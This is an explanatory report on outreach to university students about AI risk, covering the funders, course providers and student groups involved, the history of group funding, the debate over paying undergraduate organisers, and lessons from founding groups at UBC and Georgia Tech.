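# Outreach to students and early-career people about AI risk: how it is run, who does what, and what is known of its effects

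## Who runs outreach to students, and what it is meant to achieve

Organisations use courses, events and private conversations to tell university students and people early in their careers about severe dangers from advanced artificial intelligence, and to try to interest some of them in working on those dangers. Most of this outreach dates from 2021 or later. Unpaid student societies do much of the face-to-face work, and charities with paid staff supply courses, grants and advice. A main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. People in the area call this work field-building, meaning work that enlarges or strengthens a field without being research in it.

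### AI risk, and the case for more workers

AI risk here means the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over AI systems and their catastrophic misuse, for instance to make biological weapons. AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Student groups tend to describe the problem in similar terms. For example, the Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, tells newcomers that advanced AI could bring existential risks if safeguards and governance lag behind.

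The people who run these programmes think that far too few people work on AI risk. BlueDot Impact, the largest provider of introductory courses, put the full-time AI safety workforce at about 2,000 in its post *Startup studio* and said that it needed to reach 100,000 by 2030. The post gives no calculation for the 100,000, so it is best read as an ambition. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact's head, Dewi Erwan, estimated the workforce at 2,000 to 3,000. Yixiong Hao, a student director at Georgia Tech, argues that market incentives neglect the problem and that, since he can do little about it directly in the next three to five years, he can do more by persuading other capable people to work on it.

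It is less clear whether the field is short of people in general or only of particular kinds of people. Kairos (2026), a charity that supports student groups, argued in April 2026 that the biggest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, who can run projects and organisations. Its own research programme, SPAR, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for part-time projects. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to offer well over 500 places. Kairos adds that many of the extra applications were weak, though the number of strong ones also rose. With that many applicants, the field does not obviously lack willing beginners, but it may lack mentors, managers and jobs for them. Nearly everyone who publicly argues that the field needs more workers also runs a programme that depends on that argument, which is a fair reason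 to ask for numbers, though not to reject the argument.

### The kinds of organisation

Coefficient Giving is the clearest example of a funder, and it reaches most student groups only through intermediaries. In 2026 it committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which calls this one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building.

Course providers teach people wherever they live. The main one, BlueDot Impact, runs free online courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course, for people with some technical background, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by an expert facilitator. BlueDot Impact steers most people first to a more general course on where AI is heading. It also makes grants of up to $20,000 for a quick project and up to $200,000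 for someone leaving a job to enter the field.

Kairos supports the people who run student groups. Its Pathfinder programme gives organisers a budget, regular calls with an experienced organiser and a library of guides, according to Kairos's announcement when it opened the scheme. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve later that year. It also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, led by Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who have both founded student groups and now look for students willing to start a group where none exists.

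Student groups vary a good deal. The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech has a ten-member student board and a few faculty advisers. It runs guest talks, a six-week reading and discussion course, and independent projects. Its members have published 13 papers at leading conferences over two years. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring* (July 2026) highlights the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, which began by reading papers together. The Seeding Initiative's founders think these groups are now among the field's strongest sources of recruits. Other groups focus on policy. One at Yale runs a six-week course designed especially for students without technical training, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*.

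Research institutes take people who are further along. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowship in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* include workshops, competitions and teaching materials for newcomers. Volunteers run other programmes. The best known is AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in small teams on a research project, part-time and online.

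Youth and campaign groups seek political action more than they seek recruits for research. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an AI advocacy group, in July 2020 while she was in high school. Its chapters submit recommendations to governments and hold public events. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist. PauseAI Global describes it as a federation of local groups and chapters. Students join mostly as volunteers, and PauseAI's *National Groups*, a guide for organisers, suggests handing out flyers and running stalls aimed at them. PauseAI US has invited undergraduates to lead local groups for five to ten hours a week and has offered a summer internship that fits the academic calendar. It is distinct from the international body, which has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed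 PauseAI US*.

Campaigning reached campuses on a larger scale in autumn 2026. On 20 October, a group called Irreplaceable sponsored walkouts across the United States to demand a freeze on AI development. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers in Boston expected students from MIT, Harvard and at least five other universities, and planned speeches on jobs, democracy and the environment as well as public safety. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens took part at a smaller campus, the State University of New York at Purchase. Students in 2026 may well first hear about AI risk from a campaign like this, and some applicants to courses on the subject will probably already have its demands in mind.

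### From reading groups to a funded network

The present arrangement grew out of reading groups at Cambridge. In 2021 a few people there wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know where to start. BlueDot Impact recalls that the arguments were scattered across the internet and nobody taught a course, so they began to read together. That year a researcher who had worked on safety at DeepMind wrote a curriculum, which gave the groups common material. Early participants read for about two and a half hours a week, then spent an hour and a half discussing the material with four to six others. Anyone willing to facilitate could copy the format, and within about a year and a half student groups at nine universities, including Oxford, Stanford and MIT, had run the course in a single semester.

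Many of those groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that already had more than 80 university groups. In 2022 some organisers argued for separate AI safety groups, mainly because "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers to an ordinary computer science student. They thought a reading group on AI safety could draw dozens of people whom the movement's general groups would never have met. They also thought a badly run group might put people off the subject, or leave them keener to build powerful AI than to make it safe. One organiser counted 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities in mid-2022 and about 30 by November.

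The Cambridge team, meanwhile, left Cambridge Effective Altruism and became a professional organisation, BlueDot Impact. Its early 2023 alignment course consisted of eight weeks of reading and online discussion, followed by a four-week project. The team mainly hoped to attract software engineers and technical students who might go into research, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds.

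Support for the student groups took longer to come under one organisation, Kairos. Kairos was founded in mid-2024 and began by taking over two existing programmes, SPAR and a mentoring scheme for group organisers. The mentoring scheme had just left the Centre for Effective Altruism, Kairos explained at its launch. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which had long wanted to move its small grants elsewhere, closed its own programme of grants to university groups and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos combined that funding with the mentoring to create Pathfinder. By then, Kairos said it had helped start more than 40 groups.

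| What the count covers | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained by BlueDot since 2022 | over 10,000 | November 2026 | BlueDot Impact |
| Top 100 US universities that have an AI safety group | 37 | July 2026 | AI Safety Seeding Initiative |
| Organisers in Pathfinder | 65, at 51 universities in 11 countries | autumn 2025 | Kairos |
| Organisers in Pathfinder per semester | over 100 (15 at the start) | 2026 | Kairos |
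| SPAR participants | 309 | autumn 2025 | Kairos |
| Students in Georgia Tech's course per semester | over 70 | April 2026 | Georgia Tech |
| Students in Yale's policy course | over 40 | one semester of 2025 | Yale Daily News |
| High school and college students in Encode | 1,300 | undated | Encode |

These numbers cannot be added to get a total, because someone who takes courses at Georgia Tech and with BlueDot and then does a SPAR project could be counted three times. BlueDot's figure also includes its biosecurity courses. The table has no worldwide count of student groups. Pathfinder's 51 universities are those whose organisers joined one programme in one semester, and the count of 37 excludes all universities outside the US and all American ones below the top hundred.

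### From first contact to a job

Organisers intend students to move through a series of steps that ends in a paid job at a company, a government body or a non-profit. A student first comes to an event, such as the interest meeting with a free dinner that opened the Virginia AI Security Initiative's autumn 2026 term, and then applies for an introductory course. Student groups often call this course an "intro fellowship", so it can be confused with the later research fellowships, which are far harder to get into. After the course, the participant does a small project to show when applying for a research fellowship, which is a programme with a mentor, such as SPAR or the full-time MATS. After the research fellowship, the participant applies for jobs.

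Each stage recruits from the one before. BlueDot Impact runs a "project sprint" for people who finish its technical course and presents the course as preparation for specific fellowships. Its staff also look for promising participants to introduce to employers. ML4Good (2026), which runs residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, asks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or university group events. Short workshops come late in the sequence. Kairos planned six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people each, and considers them the best way it knows to move people who already understand the subject into full-time work.

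Kairos also believes that people now progress faster. It used to estimate that the strongest participants took one to three years to begin contributing, and now estimates five to nine months. The estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of Pathfinder's organisers, so it is not a forecast for ordinary members of student groups.

Students' actual paths are less orderly than the one organisers describe. Ishan Khire went to one general meeting of Georgia Tech's group as a first-year student, took the six-week course, and through people he met there began research on predicting protein structure with a member of the computing faculty. The group had succeeded in getting a student into a laboratory, but had not yet added a researcher on AI risk. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in the same group, used what he had read in the course to apply for mentorship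 at MATS, which is much closer to the path organisers describe.

### What would count as success

Khire's case depends on what the programme was for. Outreach can aim to inform people, engage them or change their careers, and evidence that settles whether it achieved one of these aims can be useless for judging another.

To find out whether a course informed its participants, someone has to test what they understand before and after it, including whether they can state the objections to what they were taught. Attendance doesn't show this, since a student can sit through six weeks of discussion and still have a muddled idea of the subject. Engagement is easier to observe, because people come back, join a project, help to run the group or turn up at a demonstration. But a campaign can draw a crowd without teaching it much. Career changes take the longest to show and are the hardest to credit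 to any one cause. Outreach can also achieve one aim without another, as when a student learns the arguments well but decides to become a doctor and so doesn't count in the placement figures.

Most organisations pursue some mixture of teaching and career aims. BlueDot Impact's stated purpose at its founding was to increase the number of people working on pressing problems "in an informed way", which ties the two together. BlueDot now reports on its home page that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles within six months, a figure that concerns only careers.

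A programme's influence on careers should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If 20 of the 100 people on a course take jobs in the field within a year, and 15 of them would have done so without it, the course has added five people to the field, although its organisers can truthfully report that 20 participants took such jobs.

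Nobody can observe the 15 directly. In 2026 Kairos searched its records and identified about 80 past participants in full-time roles at organisations that it counts as core to AI safety. It acknowledges that what they would have done otherwise is harder to establish, but credits itself with a large share of them, partly because many had dealt with no other programme and partly because of surveys before and after its programmes. But someone who had dealt only with Kairos might still have found another way into the field. Kairos reports that many recent applicants trace their interest to events in the news, such as the release of the AI model Claude Mythos, and people already interested because of the news are the most likely to have looked for a course, a mentor or a job on their own.

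## How funders, institutes and student groups divide the work

In a student group that Kairos supports, an unpaid student leads the weekly discussion, often using readings adapted from BlueDot Impact's course. The group buys food with a payment card from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that holds money for groups that are not legal entities. Kairos supplies the money on the card, and Coefficient Giving funds Kairos. A member who wants careers advice may go to 80,000 Hours, a charity that specialises in it. Research institutes mostly get involved later, when their staff mentor or hire people who have finished a course.

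| Task | Who mostly does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Coefficient Giving, through Kairos | Small grants take too much of a large funder's time |
| Curriculum | BlueDot Impact, with changes by each group | One organisation can keep the readings current for everyone |
| Training of organisers | Kairos, with experienced organisers as mentors | People who have run a group know the job |
| Legal status | BERI | A university club is not a legal entity |
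| Local teaching | Student volunteers | They know the campus and the people on it |
| Careers advice | Organisers, Kairos' mentors, 80,000 Hours | Organisers know the student, and specialists know the jobs |
| Referral to jobs | 80,000 Hours for senior people; Kairos and BlueDot Impact, informally, for beginners | Employers want a recommendation they can trust |
| Evaluation | Each organisation, of its own programmes | Each holds its own records |

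### Why the tasks fall where they do

Coefficient Giving has become too large to deal with student groups directly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A new student group may need a few hundred dollars, so it makes sense for Coefficient Giving to give Kairos one large grant and let Kairos make the small ones.

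Groups share a curriculum for a similar reason, since few students have time to choose readings from a fast-moving literature every term. However, BlueDot Impact wrote its course for a very broad audience, and *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) noted that many groups had made their own versions to suit a university. Agustín Covarrubias, who wrote this plan while working on support for AI safety groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism and later co-founded Kairos, thought there was still a lot to gain from workshops and other formats that depend less on reading. Sharing a course also has a drawback, because if it leaves out a strong objection, students on dozens of campuses may never hear it.

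Teaching stays local because volunteers can do things that a central office can't, such as approaching a professor after a lecture or noticing that a promising member has stopped coming. In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported promising results from groups that worked with faculty, research laboratories and policy groups nearby (*CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off*).

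The division of work is less settled for job referrals. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, a job advert from 2026, says that 80,000 Hours does senior headhunting well but that "nobody does this for junior talent". That slightly overstates the gap, because BlueDot Impact's staff already introduce promising participants to employers, though the work is informal. Kairos wants good matches to stop depending on whether someone thinks to ask its co-director, Neav Topaz, and it is building a shared database of candidates called Talent Commons.

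Organisations share evaluation less than any other task. Kairos counted its own past participants in full-time roles, and Open Philanthropy surveyed organisers it had funded. An exception is AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, which says it commissioned an outside firm, Arb Research, to assess its impact, though the organisers chose the firm themselves.

### How support for groups changed hands

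Before 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, ran a scheme that funded university organisers. Groups could also apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker in the movement. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy replaced CEA's scheme with its own University Organizer Fellowship, and the Infrastructure Fund stopped taking most applications from university groups. The fund was short of staff, and its managers believed choosing student organisers needed more strategic thought than they could give it.

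Bergal and Zabel, who announced the new scheme for Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund groups on AI safety, forecasting and other subjects as well as effective altruism. By then they had assessed 78 organisers and offered money to 47. They did not offer mentoring or retreats, and planned to refer organisers to other bodies for those. The Infrastructure Fund had held monthly check-ins with the organisers it funded, and it warned that the new scheme would not do so.

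CEA partly filled this gap. For two semesters in 2023, it tried pairing AI safety organisers with experienced mentors through a programme designed for effective altruism groups. The programme didn't fully suit AI safety groups. As Covarrubias pointed out, they needed technical training and a different way of presenting themselves, and few guides had been written for them. CEA decided to build a separate project and spin it off, partly to attract organisers with no connection to effective altruism. The mentoring scheme moved to Kairos when Kairos launched in October 2024. Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship.

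Open Philanthropy handed over funding of student groups to other organisations in two stages. In December 2024, Eli Rose, who worked on the funder's team, announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) that CEA would again fund effective altruism groups. Rose explained that supporting student groups takes an unusual amount of attention, and that CEA was already in regular contact with organisers while Open Philanthropy was not. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups itself because there was no clear candidate to take over. By July 2025 it thought Kairos had a strong enough team and record, and handed Kairos the funding of most of those groups.

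An organiser who started an AI safety group in 2022 and stayed for four years would have first applied to Open Philanthropy for money and found a mentor through CEA, then through Kairos. By the end, they would have gone to Kairos for both money and mentoring. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* reports that organisers received about $7.6 million in total between 2022 and 2025, across more than 100 universities and local groups. It gives no separate figure for AI safety groups.

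### What Pathfinder gives a group

Pathfinder is open to AI safety or AI policy groups anywhere in the world. Kairos says fellows must be helping to lead a group or planning to found one, and must know enough to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Mentors have typically run a university group for at least a year.

Each group first gets $500. The organiser then drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos bases the group's longer-term funding on it. The money pays for things like meals at events, room bookings and merchandise. Pathfinder also lists computing power and visiting speakers as costs it covers. Some graduate students can get a stipend for their time, but undergraduates can't.

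A student group usually can't take a grant in its own name. Kairos' form *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* explains that being an official university club does not make a group a legal entity, which requires filing papers with the government. Under the old scheme, the funder paid money into organisers' personal bank accounts, which complicated their taxes. Pathfinder instead arranges fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes a project under its own legal status. The sponsor, BERI, gives the organiser a card with a spending cap. A group with its own legal entity gets a grant instead.

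Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply at any time of year for a Pathfinder Support Grant, which provides only money. They submit a budget for the semester, their goals and the date by which they need the funds. In one round, Kairos promised to process applications by 2 February if they arrived by 23 November, about ten weeks earlier. With a wait that long, an organiser who wants money for a recruitment fair in the first week of term would need to apply well before the previous term ends.

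### The 2026 grant

Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, more than 50 times the earlier grant of $886,285, though the new money covers all of Kairos' work, including research training, workshops and new organisations. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advert that closed in September 2026, gives the student groups' share as $9.5 million over two years. Split evenly among the network's nearly 100 groups, that would be a little under $50,000 each per year, which is probably more than an ordinary reading group would spend on rooms and food.

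Kairos plans to set up a team dedicated to student groups and wants to fund regional organisers, who would each serve several groups. These organisers could be especially useful to a group whose only experienced leader is about to graduate. Kairos also plans residencies in which organisers learn from groups elsewhere, more help for student-run events, and more new groups at leading universities. These were still plans in autumn 2026, and Kairos has not published results from them.

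### Whether to pay undergraduate organisers

When Open Philanthropy launched its scheme in 2022, it wanted to pay organisers well. Bergal and Zabel argued that the work was demanding, that good organisers had other options, and that low pay had put off some promising people. As a rough test of what better pay would have to achieve, Zabel supposed that raising an organiser's rate from $20 to $35 an hour made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. An average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. She was fairly confident that this would be worth the money, leaving aside other risks. The raise costs $4,500 a year for one organiser working ten hours a week for 30 weeks, so she was in effect willing to pay $90,000 for each additional very strong group. She did not know whether higher pay would have that effect, and called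 it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

In December 2024 the funder ended stipends for new undergraduate applicants in both AI safety and effective altruism groups. According to Rose's summary of a survey of the organisers it funded, stipends had on average substantively raised their motivation, hours and self-assessed effectiveness, though the effect was "not enormous". Some said they could not have organised without the money. But organisers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of how it would look. Rose thought that students who already had to explain unusual ideas should not also have to defend their pay. He called the decision difficult and said that other funders might reasonably disagree.

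Rose gave no numbers from the survey. The respondents were receiving the stipends, so they had an obvious reason to say that the money helped, and they were also the only source on what other students thought. A survey of students who had heard about the stipends and stayed away would have been better evidence of those students' views. Zabel had also suggested in 2022 that AI safety groups could pay people with less embarrassment than effective altruism groups could, because people associate the subject with the well-paid technology industry. Rose did not say whether the survey supported this.

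Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that a funder which makes less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal is wasting money. He also thought organisers would find it harder to discuss pay with new members. They could once say that the funder paid for their time because it was worth the cost, but would now have to explain that the funder agreed it was worth the cost and worried about appearances. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this argument was circular. He said that if stipends put people off, they are less cost-effective, and a funder that takes this into account is still judging grants by cost-effectiveness. Another commenter, David T, pointed out that paid organisers may do more work than volunteers, but not enough to justify the expense. He added that paying students could weaken the appeal to altruism that is a large part of their job.

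Stein-Perlman and David T are right that reputation should be taken into account. But Habryka's point about honesty still holds, because a group that asks newcomers to follow an argument to whatever conclusion it supports will struggle to explain a rule based on what newcomers might think.

The other objection concerned poorer students. After the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) explained the changes to its groups, one organiser who ran a group alone wrote that a grant had been the most important thing in making the group possible. Without it, the organiser expected to need a paid job, and could not have combined that with both a degree and a group. Another commenter cited surveys in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and 43% of full-time American students worked. A third suspected that most people who applied for stipends wanted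 a reward for their effort and could have managed without one. CEA's Joris Pijpers agreed that it was important to know how many organisers depended on the money, but nobody in the discussion knew.

Jason, a commenter on both announcements, proposed a compromise in which only students with financial need would be paid, at no more than the usual rate for campus jobs. The funder had been offering American undergraduates about $21 to $27 an hour. He argued that running a group helps people get competitive jobs in the field, so unpaid organising favours students whose families can support them. His proposal answers most of the objections on both sides. Other students are less likely to resent an ordinary campus wage for someone who would otherwise be working in the library, and the scheme would cost far less than paying everyone. Someone would have to check who qualifies, but universities already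 do that for financial aid.

Pathfinder kept the rule that Kairos inherited and does not pay undergraduate organisers. Rose had kept stipends for graduate students, reasoning that paying them is more usual and that their time is worth more on average, and Kairos asks on its form how many graduate organisers will spend at least 15 hours a week on the group. Undergraduates have kept volunteering and Pathfinder has grown, but its growth is not evidence of how many students never applied because they needed a wage. The field has also started to pay more professionals to support the volunteers. The Head of Groups at Kairos will earn between $140,000 and $270,000, depending on experience and location.

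### Independent groups, campaign chapters and volunteer programmes

Groups in Pathfinder are independent. They choose their own names, activities and leaders, and can leave the programme and continue to meet. Kairos influences them through the budget and the mentor, and can decline to fund a group, but it doesn't require members to hold a position on AI policy. This independence suits a group that wants to attract sceptical students or work with a professor. It also means each group must build its own reputation.

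Students who start a chapter of a campaign have less to invent. PauseAI and Encode already have a name, a message and activities, so a new leader can hand out flyers or write to a legislator within weeks. But the chapter also takes on the campaign's demands and disputes, such as the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US. A chapter suits students who already agree with the campaign, but it's a poor place to teach a course that is supposed to leave people free to disagree.

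AI Safety Camp runs with little money from major funders, yet it reported 405 applications for the 32 projects in its tenth edition. For the twelfth, it asked donors for $126,000 to cover organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 of tools and computing for each project, and for up to $180,000 if it was to plan further ahead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $90,000 of matching money remaining. The camp accepts projects aimed at stopping AI development as well as technical research, a choice that many research programmes don't offer newcomers.

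This independence has left AI Safety Camp's organisers with insecure jobs and income. In an appeal before the tenth edition, the camp told donors that it had frozen a year's salary for three staff and that its operations coordinator had had to leave. In another appeal, the remaining organisers warned that their savings were running out and that the camp would probably end if they left, because restarting it would be harder than keeping it going. The camp has survived, but student groups take a risk when they plan around a programme that may close each year.

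### Depending on one funder

Central support helps small groups. A first-year student who wants to start one can now apply for money and mentoring together, and groups don't each have to learn the same lessons separately. Kairos says it provides most of the support that AI safety groups receive.

A single funder's decision can affect nearly every group. When Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends, students who disagreed had few other places to apply. The EA Infrastructure Fund warned in 2022, when it stopped funding university groups, that concentrating decisions in one funder would make errors more correlated, because no second funder could back a kind of group that the first had misjudged. The fund also thought that some students might find applying to Open Philanthropy more stressful, because the same organisation would decide on their later grants. That worry now applies to Kairos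 as well, since it funds student organisers, selects people for research programmes and recommends candidates to employers. The Support Grant form does let applicants refuse to share their data for recruitment, with a promise that refusing won't affect the decision.

Relying on one organisation for money can also cause trouble when nobody has made a bad judgement. CEA could not pay grants to groups in June or July 2025 because it was separating from its parent organisation (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Important announcement for groups*, 2025). The groups most exposed were at universities in countries such as Australia, Brazil and India, where some semesters start around then. Payments were due to resume on 11 August (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Apply now Group Support Grants are back*, 2025). These were effective altruism groups, but an interruption at Kairos or BERI could affect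 AI safety groups in the same way.

Other funders are growing. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025 and has since sped up sharply, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million. Coefficient Giving expects dozens of philanthropists to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but reports that most of this money depends on a very small number of advisers who can find and assess projects. If new donors consult the same few people, groups will have more funders to apply to, but those funders will judge them in much the same way.

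For an ordinary student group, the help is still worth the dependence. The readings are free and the facilitators are volunteers, so a group that lost its funding could keep teaching its course if it had a room, though it would lose meals, retreats and computing power. Regional organisers and Kairos' own staff would be worse off if Coefficient Giving did not renew its two-year grant. A group can protect itself with little effort by keeping its own member list and course materials, and by applying for whatever money its university gives to clubs. A funder could reduce the risk by paying a second organisation to make small grants to groups by its own criteria, even if that duplicated some work.

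### Tasks that nobody owns

Some work goes undone because each organisation can reasonably assume that another is responsible for it. In 2022 Bergal and Zabel listed five useful projects that had no clear "owner" among the organisations supporting student groups. They wanted someone to write good guides for groups outside effective altruism, run events for organisers, send experienced people to help new organisers at the start of the year, introduce promising members to professionals, and find students who could found new groups. Open Philanthropy invited others to apply for funding for these projects but did not take them on itself.

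Organisers got some kinds of support much sooner than others. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, ran a retreat for leading AI safety organisers in February 2023. Guides took longer. In December 2023, Covarrubias found that AI safety groups still lacked extensive resources. He thought one person working on it about a third of the time could put together a basic collection in two months, but nobody had been responsible for doing so. Kairos was still considering residencies for organisers in 2026, and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative began a systematic search for founders only that year.

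Open Philanthropy had offered to pay, but money alone did not solve the problem. For the guides, the change came when CEA gave one person the job of supporting AI safety groups and enough time to do it. But CEA had stepped in only because no other organisation had, and its staff were mostly specialists in effective altruism groups.

The same student may pass through more than one organisation. Each can follow that student, but none has the job of working out how much the others contributed. Covarrubias thought that even the most detailed models of what field-building programmes achieve were too simple, and might miss how a student group affects people beyond its members. He estimated that one person could build a better model in under two months, using less than a third of their time. Using that model well would also require records from several organisations.

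## Starting a student group and keeping it going

Most student groups began when one student who already cared about AI risk decided to do something about it on campus. Since July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative has been looking for such students.

### Finding a founder

Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group. Even within the top 30, about 200,000 students attend a university without one, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, by the initiative's leaders, Chin and Rodskog (2026). That figure counts everyone enrolled, so it is weak evidence of how many want a group.

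Founders are rare, in their view, because a student has to meet several conditions at once. The student must have heard of AI risk at a university where no group teaches it. They must also know that help such as Pathfinder exists, which usually means that they read specialist forums, went to a conference or knew someone who told them. And they must be willing to speak in public and become known on campus as "the AI safety person", usually alone. The work also takes a lot of time, and the students best suited to it tend to be busy with other ambitious plans.

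Chin and Rodskog search LinkedIn, Reddit and online chat groups for candidates, and ask people in the field for referrals, including unlikely ones. Candidates then have a 20-minute call, which needs no preparation, to check whether they share the initiative's aims, know enough about AI safety, take initiative and have the time. Students who pass get help with finding co-founders, building a website, planning and applying to Pathfinder. For the most promising groups, Chin and Rodskog may do some of the organising themselves through the autumn, or send volunteers from other groups. That would relieve a busy founder, but a group that relies on outside help for its first term could struggle when that help ends.

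The initiative assumes that capable founders already exist and that nobody has asked them. There is some evidence for this from the University of Pennsylvania, one of its 36 priority universities. Two students about to start their second year announced in August that they were reviving the AI safety group there, and they thanked the initiative for pushing them to begin (Hazem and galchen2 (2026), in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*). But people at conferences had also urged them to do it, so the initiative may only have led them to start sooner. Hazem had also tried and failed to find founders for effective altruism groups at four other colleges around Philadelphia. Searching may work better for AI safety, which more students have heard of. A fair test would be to count how many of the new groups still meet after their founders have left.

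### From one student to a first course

A group can form quickly, as one did at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh recall that they met organisers from other universities at a three-day workshop in May 2024, just before their final year. Over the summer they joined the mentoring scheme that later became Pathfinder, which helped them plan and apply for money. Josh built a website from a template in less than a day. They looked for co-founders at events, in the effective altruism club and in online chat groups. Most people they asked knew nobody suitable, but they soon had a team of four.

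Their launch event drew more than 50 people. Guests first placed themselves along a line to show how much they agreed with statements about AI, then heard a short presentation, ate homemade sandwiches and talked in small groups. That evening, three guests offered to help. By the end of the year, two of them had joined the core team, which then had 12 members.

Lucy and Josh chose not to register as an official club because of the paperwork, and then struggled all year to find rooms. Registration would have made booking easier, and they advise founders who skip it to befriend professors or graduate students who can book rooms. The paperwork may be light at some universities. UC San Diego (2025) lists its AI alignment group with a purpose, principal members and a fund manager, which a founding team has to settle anyway. Founders can also avoid the problem by starting inside an existing society.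 *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* describes how a technical group did this, though its founders no longer endorse everything in that account.

The UBC group's first plan had two weaknesses. One of its goals was to get one to three students "really excited" about AI safety, and the founders later realised that they had no way to tell whether they had met goals like that. They had also defined AI safety broadly enough to cover bias and deepfakes as well as extinction. Most of the people who joined cared mainly about present-day harms and wanted the group to discuss those, which was not why Lucy and Josh had started it. They now suggest that a group focused on catastrophic risks start small, establish that focus and expand later. A group could avoid some of the conflict by saying plainly on its posters what it is about.

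UBC's group spent most of its budget on food, paying 10 to 13 Canadian dollars per person for each dinner. At that price, feeding all 32 people on its first course every week for seven weeks would have cost about C$2,200 to C$2,900. Pathfinder gives a group only $500 at the start, so a founder who plans to serve dinner needs the larger budget approved early. Lucy and Josh recommend setting a budget for each programme instead of each month, and telling the team in advance which costs the group will reimburse.

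A group's first course should be one its team can lead. The UBC group had nobody to teach a course on AI governance, so it ran a drop-in policy reading group. Facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning sessions for about five people. In the same semester the group ran four cohorts of a technical course, a discussion group and a speaker event. Lucy and Josh concluded that they had tried too much too soon. For a team of four, one introductory course and a social event would probably have been enough.

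Founders also need to start before term begins. For autumn 2026, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) lists an application deadline of 28 July and a kickoff event on 7 August, and says each organiser should apply separately. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative held its interest meeting on 26 August and closed course applications on 6 September. A founder on that timetable would want co-founders by mid-July, which is when Chin and Rodskog announced their search. Someone who misses the autumn can start in the second semester, but interest is usually lower then. At UBC, for example, applications to the technical course fell from 58 to 26.

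### Running the team

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has had longer to learn how to run a team. It has 50 to 100 active members and describes itself as the largest AI safety organisation in Atlanta. In 2025-26 it held eight speaker events and took promising members to Washington and to a technical conference in Berkeley.

The group finds most of its organisers through its introductory course. Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that over 90% of organisers and engaged members had taken the course, while fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members. Each semester the group invites promising graduates of the course to apply to become organisers.

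Applicants then do a two-week work trial, carrying out ordinary tasks for the group, and the existing organisers keep those who do well enough. Khire, yix and colleagues say in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that a trial shows what an application or interview rarely does, such as how fast someone replies, whether they finish what they start, how they get on with the team and whether they care enough to put in the hours. This is plausible, since organisers spend most of their time on such tasks. But Khire and colleagues don't compare these recruits with organisers chosen in other ways. A trial that rewards long hours will also favour students who don't need a paid job. A group could reduce that bias by setting a few fixed tasks and saying how long each should take.

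New organisers also get an experienced partner, whom they meet for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Khire and colleagues think that people who know AI safety well, such as the research and policy leads, should not spend their time on routine jobs like filling in finance spreadsheets or processing course applications, so newcomers do those jobs. The meetings matter partly because, without regular conversations about the subject and the group's plans, a newcomer could spend a year booking rooms and still be unable to lead the group.

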